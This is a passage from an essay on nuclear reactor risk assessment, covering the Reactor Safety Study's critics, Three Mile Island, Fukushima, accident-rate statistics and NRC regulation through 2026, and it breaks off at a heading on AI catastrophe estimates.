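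These members also argued from near misses, which should happen more often than complete accidents. Suppose that sequences missing from the trees caused one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, 20 times the study's total, and that one in ten of their near misses became a meltdown. There would then be one near miss per 100 reactor-years, or about three in the 300 reactor-years on record, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. The reviewers knew of no unforeseen near miss, except possibly the fire at Browns Ferry.

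Other members had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist on the panel, questioned in two footnotes whether the method could show with high confidence, for a system as complex as a nuclear plant, that the combined frequency of all known and unknown accident sequences was well below the limit set by experience. In 1978 that limit was about one meltdown in 100 reactor-years, 200 times the study's estimate.

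Von Hippel had a good point, since a calculation can show that the listed accident sequences are rare, but evidence about unlisted ones has to come from elsewhere. The record was too short for the lack of meltdowns to be strong evidence that unlisted sequences were rare. The lack of near misses was stronger evidence, but only if engineers recognised near misses when they happened.

Two such accidents had already happened when the reviewers finished their work in September 1978. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments indicated that the reactor had too much water. The fuel survived because the reactor was running at low power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. In March 1978 a worker at the Rancho Seco plant in California dropped a light bulb into a control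 panel, which cut power to many of the instruments and caused the reactor to cool too quickly. The reviewers' chapter on completeness mentions neither event.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the Davis-Besse sequence happened again at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, this time at nearly full power. The pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then failed to close. According to the EPRI Journal (1980), a magazine of the electricity industry's research institute, coolant kept escaping while the system appeared from the standard readings to be overfilling. Steam in the core was pushing water up into the tank where the level was measured. The operators sharply reduced emergency cooling, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve. About half of the core melted.

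Rasmussen's team had covered much of this sequence:

| Step at Three Mile Island | Treatment in the Reactor Safety Study |
|---|---|
| The main feedwater pumps stop | Included as a transient |
| Closed valves block the backup feedwater for eight minutes | Included as a type of maintenance error |
| A relief valve sticks open | Included as a possible result of a transient |
| Operators turn down emergency cooling that is working | Not modelled as a deliberate action |
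| The core partly melts but stays inside the reactor vessel | Excluded by the assumption that any melting spreads to the whole core |

The study had also identified transients, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the accident involved all three. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's finding.

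In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, the Commission's research director, Robert Minogue (1983), judged that analysts could readily have predicted which functions and systems would fail. The trees were poor at modelling errors of commission, in which someone does something harmful rather than forgetting to do something useful. Such errors are much harder to list than the steps people might skip in a known procedure, because people can do almost anything if their instruments mislead them.

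Applying one plant's results to others caused a separate problem. Three Mile Island's reactor came from a different manufacturer than Surry's, and in its design an ordinary loss of feedwater was enough to open the relief valve, which could then stick open. Surry's valve opened much less often, so a tree with the right branches but Surry's numbers underestimated how often the valve would stick open at Three Mile Island. Checking whether the list of sequences was complete would not reveal this error.

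The accident also showed that some of the study's assumptions were too pessimistic. The vessel held the molten fuel, the containment stayed intact, and little radioactivity escaped. Rasmussen's team had expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant, and this one did even less than their trees implied.

American commercial reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then. The chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2% at the study's rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 10% at the top of its stated range, one in 4,000. One meltdown in 400 reactor-years is about 14 times more likely if the true rate is one in 1,000 than if it is one in 20,000. This is substantial evidence that the estimate was too low for the reactors of the 1970s, though a single accident can't show by how much.

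### Learning from near misses

Lewis and colleagues had recommended analysing near misses with the study's own methods. The Commission responded by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could form part of a sequence leading to core damage.

In the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports that plants had filed on faults and incidents from 1969 to 1979. They kept an event if a safety function had failed completely, if more than one had become less reliable, or if something unusual had happened that could start an accident, such as a total loss of outside power. They examined 529 events in detail and classed 169 as precursors.

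The analysts drew event trees for each precursor, marked what had actually failed, and calculated the chance that the rest of the accident would have followed. If only a safety system had been broken, they estimated the chance that an initiating event would occur before anyone repaired it. Fifty-two precursors had at least a one in 1,000 chance of severe core damage.

Adding up these chances and dividing by the reactor-years gives an accident rate, in which ten events with a one in ten chance of core damage count as much as one accident. The rate was 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the study's estimate. Most of that rate came from three events, whose scores correspond to a chance of core damage of 1 for Three Mile Island, about 0.4 for the Browns Ferry fire and about 0.25 for the light bulb at Rancho Seco. Rasmussen's team had put the chance of core damage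 from the Browns Ferry fire at one in 300, more than 100 times lower.

Many of the individual frequencies and failure probabilities in the precursor data agreed with the study's to within a factor of ten. This supports the study less than it might seem to, because if the estimates for two steps in a sequence are each ten times too low, the estimate for the sequence is 100 times too low. Minogue thought that failures from shared causes and subtle interactions between systems explained much of the difference between the totals.

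The estimate was very uncertain. About half of it came from the Three Mile Island accident. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory centre that did the work, asked in the preface whether anyone could say if such an accident should be expected once every 4 years or once every 100. He suggested the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the power companies had founded after the accident, concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. Dividing by 30 gives 57 to 150 accidents per million reactor-years, close to the study's 50. The institute argued that the event trees did not match the plants' actual equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising. Those criticisms concern the reactors as they were in the 1970s and could well be right. But the institute also counted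 the expected benefit of repairs made after the accidents, and added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years. Both adjustments lower the estimate without showing that the earlier reactors were safer than the programme had estimated.

After the reviews, the programme lowered its range only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000. Minogue compared this with an average of about 0.3 per 1,000 in the plant risk assessments published by then. He considered the two sets of results compatible if one left out the three largest precursors, assuming repairs had made them unlikely to happen again.

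A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years, roughly a tenth of the earlier rate. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, which covers those years, found that most kinds of failure had become less frequent, though not every decrease was statistically significant. The 0.25 estimate rests on only eight precursors with more than a one in 1,000 chance of core damage. Even at a rate of one meltdown in 400 reactor-years, the roughly 70 American reactors then running had about a 70% chance of going two years without one.

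The programme was better at finding gaps in the trees. Minogue wrote that Rancho Seco arguably belonged to a class of accident that risk assessments had not treated before. If a reactor vessel cools suddenly while still under high pressure, the stress can crack steel that years of radiation have made brittle. Rasmussen's team had put the chance of a vessel rupture at one in ten million per year. Most of the other precursors fitted sequences analysts already knew, but they often involved faults nobody had listed. Minogue thought it unreasonable to expect analysts to find every such fault in advance.

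### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down, and their diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled nearly all the generators, along with switchboards and batteries. All three cores melted over the next few days.

Risk analysts had known for decades that a plant could lose outside power, then its backup supply, then heat removal. This sequence was already one of the main ways a meltdown could happen at Surry. The Japanese assessments left out the tsunami that made the backup supply fail. They concentrated on equipment failures and human errors inside the plant, and assumed that the design had already dealt with flooding. The same gap was common elsewhere. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015)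 reports that many risk assessments cover only normal operation, or only accidents that begin inside the plant.

The factor-of-two test shows how much this mattered. Suppose all the internal failures at a plant add up to one meltdown in 20,000 years, and a wave above a certain height is almost certain to cause a meltdown. The wave then doubles the total unless it is rarer than once in 20,000 years. No written record goes back that far, so an analyst can leave out the tsunami only with strong geological evidence that such waves are extremely rare.

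Before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, people knew about the tsunami hazard but had not included it in the risk estimate or the plant's defences. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, point out that researchers had documented earlier tsunamis of more than 10 metres in the area. This evidence emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and neither the operator nor the regulator acted on it. In 2008 the operator itself calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, when the plant was prepared for less than 6.

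The trees also treated each reactor separately. At Fukushima, crews had to handle three meltdowns at once, and a hydrogen explosion at one reactor damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid for the others. The chance of repairing one reactor in time therefore depended on what was happening at the others. The same tsunami nearly caused meltdowns at Fukushima Daini, another plant a few miles to the south.

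*Resilient design in nuclear energy*, by Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues (2024), traces the largest release of radioactivity to the failure to vent the containment of the Unit 2 reactor. They recommend measures that assume an accident may happen despite every effort to prevent it. Such measures are a practical answer to incompleteness, because a plan for coping without electricity is useful even if the power fails for a reason nobody has listed.

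### Four accidents or six reactors

In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) reported that the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011. They counted four core melts: Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011. They treated Fukushima as one accident because its three meltdowns had the same cause. The rate is about one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years.

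With so few events, chance has a large effect on the result. Rose and Sweeting calculated a 95% interval by finding how low or high the expected number of accidents could be before four became surprising. The chance of four or more accidents is 2.5% if the expected number is 1.09, and the chance of four or fewer is 2.5% if it is 10.24. Dividing the reactor-years by these two numbers gives a range from one accident in 13,548 reactor-years to one in 1,442.

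About 400 reactors have run in each year since then without another known core melt, which brings the total to roughly 20,700 reactor-years by the end of 2026. The same method gives these results:

| Period and count | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| To 2011, four accidents | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 1,400 |
| To 2011, six reactors | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 1,100 |
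| To 2026, four accidents | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| To 2026, six reactors | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 9,400 to 1 in 1,600 |

Fukushima should count once in an estimate of how often the world will have a nuclear disaster, but three times in an estimate of how likely a given reactor is to melt, because all three reactors were running and all three melted. The study estimates meltdowns per reactor-year, so the fairest comparison counts six meltdowns. But the intervals in the six-reactor rows are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the six meltdowns were independent, and the record contains only four independent events.

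On these figures, meltdowns have been about four to six times as frequent as the study estimated. That is close to the small multiple that some of the 1978 reviewers were willing to accept. It also fits von Hippel's doubt, since narrowing the range this far took decades of experience and several meltdowns. The interval for four accidents up to 2026 just excludes the study's rate of one in 20,000. At that rate, the chance of four or more accidents in 20,700 reactor-years is about 2%.

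The definition of a core melt matters even more than how to count Fukushima. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted ten melts, again treating Fukushima as one. Their list includes several early experimental reactors, two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Ten melts in about 14,500 reactor-years is a rate of one per 1,450, with an interval of roughly one per 3,000 to one per 790. Rose and Sweeting used two lists of nuclear accidents, one from the Guardian newspaper and one from the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, and did not count the French and East German melts. Countries report nuclear incidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it keeps each report public for only 12 months, so researchers have to piece together the history from other sources.

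An accident rate can also be misread as a probability. Two months after Fukushima, the French analysts Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche counted four reactor accidents, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,000 reactor-years. They multiplied this rate by 30 years and by the number of reactors, got 0.49 for France's 58 reactors and 1.22 for Europe's 143, and concluded that a European accident was certain. But 1.22 is the expected number of accidents, and the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−1.22), or about 70%. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance falls to about 46%.

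### Estimates from the same few events

Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that the rate has never changed, although reactors in 2010 were very different from those in 1960. To see how much this assumption matters, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four models to their ten core melts and calculated the rate with and without Fukushima:

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after Fukushima | Increase |
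|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% |
| Constant rate, combined with an earlier risk assessment | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% |
| Rate that declines steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3-fold |
| Recent years count for more | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44-fold |

The second model starts from a prior estimate, written as a accidents in b reactor-years, and adds the observed accidents y and reactor-years E:

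rate = (a + y) / (b + E)

A prior of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, updated with ten accidents in about 15,000, gives a rate of 11/25,000, or about one in 2,300 reactor-years. The prior counts as 10,000 reactor-years of evidence, so it still affects the estimate after half a century of operation. Someone who trusted the risk assessment less would choose a smaller b, so that the accident record largely determined the estimate.

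The third model predicted poorly. Its estimate from the year before Fukushima implies one accident in about 240 years across 433 reactors. The fourth reduces the weight of past evidence by about 19% a year, so a single new accident outweighs decades of safe operation. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer it because a statistical test rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. Their abstract gives the increase in the estimated rate after Fukushima as tenfold, but their table shows 44-fold. After Fukushima, the highest of the four estimates is about 60 times the lowest, entirely because of different assumptions about how quickly old evidence goes out of date.

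Including less serious events gives researchers more data. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, collected 216 incidents and accidents across the nuclear industry, including fuel plants and waste stores, and measured each by its cost. The rate of events costing at least $20 million, of which there were 104, fell sharply after the 1960s, then levelled off after Chernobyl at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or around one a year worldwide.

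In Wheatley and colleagues' earlier dataset of 174 events, the median cost of the larger accidents fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, but the most expensive ones became more extreme. The chance that an accident costs more than x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−0.55), so an accident is about 28% as likely to cost more than 10x as to cost more than x. With a tail this heavy, a few disasters make up most of the total cost, and Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of it in the larger dataset.

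Wheatley and colleagues estimate that a fleet of 388 reactors has a 50% chance of an accident at least as expensive as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. That is about one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years, a rate that can't be compared directly with a rate of core melts because most core melts cost far less. The earlier analysis had put that interval at 50 years, and estimates from a model fitted to so few large accidents will keep changing as the data change.

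### Better plants and different designs

One of nuclear engineers' two main replies to these comparisons is that designs differ, so accidents at Chapelcross, a gas-cooled plant in Scotland, and Chernobyl, a Soviet plant without a Western-style containment, are weak evidence about an American plant. Removing them leaves two accidents, Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Dividing by all 14,766 reactor-years, which is too many once those designs are excluded, gives a rate of about one in 7,400 per reactor-year, with an interval from one in 61,000 to one in 2,000. The study's estimate falls well inside that range.

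So the record for reactors of this general type is too short to refute the study's estimate, but it doesn't confirm it either. The remaining accidents are hard to dismiss as failures of foreign designs. Three Mile Island was an American pressurised-water reactor, and two of the reactors that melted at Fukushima were the same General Electric type as Peach Bottom. Counting the Fukushima meltdowns separately brings the total back to four and the rate back to about one in 3,700.

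The other reply is that plants have improved. Wheatley and colleagues describe how each major accident led to changes. Three Mile Island led to realistic control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and Fukushima led to designs that can remove decay heat for long periods without mains or generator power. Some engineers conclude that every accident happens to a reactor unlike the previous ones, so there is no stable accident rate. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem with people and companies that learn from their losses, and still find regular patterns in the data.

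The evidence for learning is mixed. Using Sovacool's list, Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of all known incidents fell from about 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. Using the Guardian's shorter list, they found no clear improvement after the first few hundred reactor-years. The United States had 54 recorded accidents in 3,731 reactor-years, more than three times the rate elsewhere. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or only reported more of them.

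*How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) presents its results as support for the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that major accidents are unavoidable in systems like nuclear plants. The data don't establish this, because four accidents in half a century are compatible with a rate that has fallen considerably. At the paper's rate of one accident per 3,700 reactor-years, the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since 2011 would have produced 1.6 accidents on average, with about a 20% chance of none. The absence of accidents in that period is therefore mild evidence of improvement.

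If reactors have become safer since 1979, the old record overstates today's risk, but that would not make the original estimate right, because it described the reactors of the 1970s. However, if analysts drop each accident from the count once engineers have fixed its cause, as Minogue did with the three largest precursors, the count will always be close to zero. Those repairs make the known sequences less likely, but the next serious accident may come from a sequence that no one has fixed because no one has taken it seriously, as with the tsunami at Fukushima in 2011.

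## How regulators used the results after the 1978 review

Regulators had to decide what to do with the Reactor Safety Study before most of that accident record existed. In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall, whose House committee oversaw the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the agency's chairman that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. Udall asked for an independent group to write a new summary. According to Bartel, the chairman offered a technical review instead, and the NRC appointed the seven experts under Harold Lewis.

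### A sound method and an inscrutable study

Lewis and colleagues judged the method much more favourably than the study itself. They called the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities where there was enough data. They wanted the NRC to use it more widely, mainly to direct inspections, research and licensing work toward the largest risks.

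The reviewers called the study itself "inscrutable". Readers could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end, which made the study hard for outside experts to check. The reviewers were certain that its error bands were too narrow but could not say whether its estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low.

Because the estimate may be wrong in either direction by an unknown amount, it can't serve as an upper or lower bound. A ranking of accidents is more robust, because an error that affects every sequence equally changes the total but not the order. The reviewers therefore advised the NRC to avoid using absolute probabilities for individual systems unless it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty.

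### The quarrel over the Executive Summary

Most politicians and members of the public who read any of the study read only its Executive Summary, which had graphs comparing the risks of reactors with those of air crashes, earthquakes and hurricanes. *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, opened with the popular version of the study's finding, that a serious nuclear accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city.

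The graphs used similar lines for air crashes, which happen often enough to count, and reactor accidents, whose risk was calculated with an error of unknown size. The summary also gave little prominence to harm other than early deaths, although the study had calculated delayed cancers, thyroid damage and contaminated land. Lewis said on the programme that nobody should have presented the document as a summary of the report.

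The comparisons mattered because people used them in Congress. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for which the Atomic Energy Commission had prepared WASH-740, limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. Congress renewed it in 1975, and Udall complained that supporters had cited the new study as near-absolute assurance that reactors were safe. A cap on liability matters only in the largest accidents, for which the study's estimates were among its least certain.

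In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary. The agency said the summary understated both the consequences and the uncertainties, the peer review had been inadequate, and nobody should use the absolute risk figures uncritically. The New York Times reported the decision under the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study".

Accounts differ on how this affected use of the method. Lewis said days later that the NRC seemed to have accepted all his group's recommendations. But Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to Wellock's NRC blog post *The Reactor Safety Study*. The review committee whose report Taylor sent to the commissioners in 1990 remembered an instruction to avoid the method altogether. Its chairman, Herbert Kouts, had served on Lewis's panel. If the committee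 remembered correctly, the NRC discouraged use of the method in response to a review that had recommended using it more widely.

European regulators had fewer doubts. A German risk study reached results similar to Rasmussen's, and both Germany and Sweden changed plant designs to reduce the risks that such studies identified. In the United States, the accident at Three Mile Island two months after the NRC's statement revived the method, because Rasmussen's study had anticipated much of what happened. By 1982 the NRC's chairman described risk assessment as important to licensing, new designs and inspection priorities.

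### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, had published its own critique of the study. One of its contractors compared that critique with the 1978 review in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. The two agreed on most issues but disagreed about failed shutdowns and about whether the study's numbers were more likely to be too high or too low.

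The contractor concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst a little under four times too low. Applying these factors to the headline figure of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years gives a best estimate of one in 240,000 and a worst case of about one in 5,000.

The accident record fits the worst case much better. At a rate of one meltdown per 240,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in the 400 or so American reactor-years up to Three Mile Island would have been about 0.2%. The expected number of meltdowns in the roughly 20,700 reactor-years worldwide to the end of 2026 would have been 0.09, but six reactors melted. Foreign designs account for some of those meltdowns, but Three Mile Island was an American reactor.

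The contractor also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so the industry's defence of the central estimate supported the reviewers' main criticism of the uncertainty range.

### What ranking achieved

The check-valve sequence shows what the study could do without an accurate total. Check valves let water flow in only one direction. At Surry, they separated the high-pressure water around the core from the low-pressure pipes of the emergency cooling system. If they failed, the reactor's water could burst those pipes outside the containment. The core would then lose its coolant, and radioactivity would have a path to the outside air that nobody could close.

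Check-valve failure accounted for 4 of the roughly 42 meltdowns per million reactor-years from Surry's main accident sequences, fewer than small pipe breaks did. But it was one of the main contributors to large releases, because most other meltdowns would begin inside a working containment. Kouts's committee counted the discovery among the study's most important insights.

Regular testing was a cheap remedy. A broken check valve is hard to notice while another valve still holds back the pressure. Suppose each of two valves fails on average once in 1,000 years (an invented figure). If nobody tests them for 40 years, the chance that both have failed by the end is about 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. If a crew tests both every year and repairs any fault, the chance that both fail in the same year over the same period is about 40 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00004, which is 40 times lower.

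In 1981 the NRC ordered more than 30 plants with this kind of arrangement to test the valves for leaks. The case for testing would have been just as strong even if all the study's probabilities had been ten times too low. By 1990 the estimate for the sequence at Surry was 1.6 per million.

Regulators acted more slowly on other findings. The study identified a total loss of electricity as a main route to a meltdown, but the NRC did not adopt a rule requiring plants to cope with such a loss until 1988.

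### How safe is safe enough

A ranking shows which risk to reduce next, but not when to stop. In 1986 the NRC addressed that question in a policy statement on safety goals, which set two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

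Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident and about a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The objectives allow one-thousandth of each risk, or about 5 in 10 million and about 2 in a million per year.

Checking a plant against these objectives requires models of weather, evacuation and radiation damage, so the NRC adopted two simpler benchmarks. The first is a core damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 per reactor-year, counting accidents that badly damage the fuel. The second is a frequency of no more than one in 100,000 per reactor-year for large early releases, which happen before people nearby can get away. A plant at the second benchmark meets the objective for prompt deaths if such a release would give an average person within a mile no more than a 5% chance of dying, since 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005.

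The Reactor Safety Study estimated 50 meltdowns per million reactor-years, half the first benchmark of 100 per million. The worldwide record, about one badly damaged reactor per 3,500 reactor-years, is nearly three times the benchmark. If every American reactor were exactly at the benchmark, a fleet of about 95 would average one badly damaged core per century. The goals guide the NRC's rule-making and are not legal limits for individual plants.

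### Five plants in 1990

NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 analysis of five plants, updated the earlier study's estimates for Surry and Peach Bottom and added three other plants. It also estimated the risk from fires and earthquakes at those two plants. The 1978 reviewers had doubted the earlier study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes contributed very little to the risk.

| Core damage per million reactor-years | Surry | Peach Bottom |
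|---|---|---|
| 1975, main routes (medians) | 42 | 28 |
| 1990, failures inside the plant (median) | 23 | 1.9 |
| 1990, failures inside the plant (mean) | 40 | 4.5 |
| 1990, fires (mean) | 11 | 20 |
| 1990, earthquakes, Livermore hazard estimates (mean) | 120 | 77 |
| 1990, earthquakes, EPRI hazard estimates (mean) | 25 | 3.1 |

The estimate for failures inside Peach Bottom fell by a factor of about 15, partly because analysts now took into account that operators could release steam from the containment when normal heat removal failed. Lewis's panel had expected a correction in this direction when it said that the study neglected operators' ability to improvise.

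Fires at Peach Bottom contributed over four times as much as all the internal failures together, and the reviewers' doubts turned out to be justified. The earthquake estimates depended on which experts the analysts used. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI had each estimated how often strong earthquakes would hit the sites, and for Peach Bottom the results differed by a factor of 25. The means add up to about 170 per million for Surry and 100 for Peach Bottom with Livermore's estimates, at or above the NRC's benchmark, and to about 76 and 28 with EPRI's, below it.

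For internal failures alone, the means for the five plants ranged from about 4 per million at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 340 per million at Zion in Illinois. With a spread this wide, two plants could reveal little about a whole fleet. Much of Zion's total came from one support system that cooled both the emergency pumps and the seals of the main coolant pumps. Its failure could start a leak and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Zion's owner, Commonwealth Edison, committed to changes that would make the most important accident sequences less likely.

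### Limits on changes

In 1995 the NRC issued a policy statement calling for more use of risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed, and as a complement to its existing rules. Three years later Regulatory Guide 1.174 turned this into a procedure for plant owners who want to change the terms of their licences, for example to test a pump less often. The guide limits how much a change may increase the mean core damage frequency:

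| Increase per million reactor-years | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers the request, unless there are signs that the plant's total is well above 100 |
| 1 to 10 | Considers the request if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider the request |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. The guide also requires attention to the cumulative effect of many small increases.

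As in the early fault-tree comparisons of two designs, many errors cancel when analysts calculate only a difference. They do not cancel if the change affects the very thing the model gets wrong. Suppose the owner of the earlier two-pump cooling system wants to test the pumps less often, which would raise each pump's failure probability from 0.03 to 0.04. Leaks require the system 0.0008 times a year, and the core suffers damage if the system fails. There are two ways to calculate the increase:

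- If the pumps fail independently, the system's failure probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0111, and core damage becomes more frequent by about 0.9 per million reactor-years.
- If 10% of pump failures come from shared causes, the system's failure probability rises from 0.0127 to 0.0146, and the increase is about 1.5 per million.

The same request falls in a different row of the table depending on one assumption about shared causes.

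Plant owners and regulators also estimate different risks for the same events. Since 2000 the NRC has graded safety violations by how much they increase the core damage frequency. Green means an increase of less than 1 per million reactor-years, white 1 to 10, yellow 10 to 100, and red more than 100. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, Lochbaum (2017) compared industry and NRC estimates for ten yellow and red findings. The industry's estimates averaged 12.7% of the NRC's. The closest match was for a 2005 violation at Palo Verde in Arizona, where the industry's estimate was half the NRC's. For the ten most serious precursors of 1969 to 1979, the average had been 11.8%, so decades of better data and models had barely narrowed the gap.

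This sample probably exaggerates the usual disagreement, because a finding becomes yellow or red only if the NRC's own estimate is high. Even so, a factor of eight is nearly enough to move a finding by a whole colour. Lochbaum quotes a 1975 memo in which Stephen Hanauer, who had recruited Rasmussen, wrote that "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything". That is too harsh for the check valves, where the conclusion held despite large errors, but it is a fair warning about decisions that depend on which side of a threshold a number falls.

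### Why fixed margins remained

The older approach to reactor safety uses no explicit probabilities. Engineers assume a standard set of accidents, such as a large pipe break, and assume that one safety component also fails. They choose pessimistic values for uncertain quantities and show that temperatures and pressures stay within fixed limits.

Even at the height of the study's influence, the industry kept these margins, although a Westinghouse executive said on the 1979 programme that the estimates, taken literally, would have justified relaxing them. Regulatory Guide 1.174 is similarly cautious and requires more than meeting its numerical limits. A proposed change must also comply with existing rules or have an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and allow the owner to monitor its effects.

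The main reason is that no risk model is certain to be complete. Suppose plant A has a calculated core damage frequency of 1 per million reactor-years and no containment. Plant B has a frequency of 10 per million and a containment that fails in one in ten such accidents. By these figures, both release radioactivity about once per million reactor-years. If the analysts have overlooked sequences that add 100 per million at each plant, plant A's release frequency becomes 101 per million and plant B's becomes 11. The containment limits the damage from an accident nobody predicted, unless the accident also bypasses it, as the check-valve sequence would have done.

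Fixed rules can also fail, because someone has to choose which accidents to design for. American regulators concentrated on the largest pipe breaks, which Rasmussen's team found contributed little to the risk, and Fukushima Daiichi's owner prepared for a tsunami much smaller than the one that hit. It makes sense to use risk models alongside fixed rules, because the models can show where the design accidents are badly chosen, and the rules' safety margins still give some protection where the models are incomplete.

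### American rules in 2026

Regulators now have a version of this combination written for new reactors. The NRC developed its older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, around reactors cooled by ordinary water. In 2019 Congress told the agency to write rules for any reactor technology by the end of 2027. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the new rules, Part 53, came out more than a year early. They took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that applicants can still use the older rules instead.

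An applicant under Part 53 must carry out a PRA, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two, and update it at least every five years. *Analysis requirements* (2026), in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires applicants to use the results when they choose which accidents to analyse, decide which equipment matters most, and judge whether defence in depth is adequate. They must still analyse a set of design-basis accidents by fixed, conservative methods that give credit only to equipment classed as safety-related. eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) defines defence in depth as a way to compensate for uncertainties, so that safety never depends on a single layer.

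NRC's *Part 53* omits the older requirement to assume that any one safety component fails, on the grounds that it ignores how much each component matters to risk. The requirement treats an unreliable pump and a very reliable valve alike, and it offers little protection against a cause that disables several components. However, it does not depend on failure data, which is very scarce for new types of reactor.

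Rules for existing plants are also changing. An executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to revise all its regulations, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the proposal would set numerical thresholds to separate accidents that a plant's design must withstand from rarer ones that need a lighter analysis. Owners could use risk calculations to show that a change to a plant raises the chance of an accident only minimally, and could propose their own risk-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones. The NRC estimated net savings of $1.86 billion for itself and the industry.

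Thresholds make decisions more predictable, but they depend on absolute frequencies, the numbers Lewis and colleagues trusted least. The problem is greatest for rare external hazards, such as the earthquakes on which Livermore and EPRI differed 25-fold. A separate proposal in September would apply a more graded, risk-informed approach to earthquake design (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). By then the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rules the order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

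According to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026), the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order in October 2026. The change lets applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. For designs with no commercial record, those tests may be the only source of failure data from the same equipment doing the same job.

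## AI catastrophe estimates written as chains of steps

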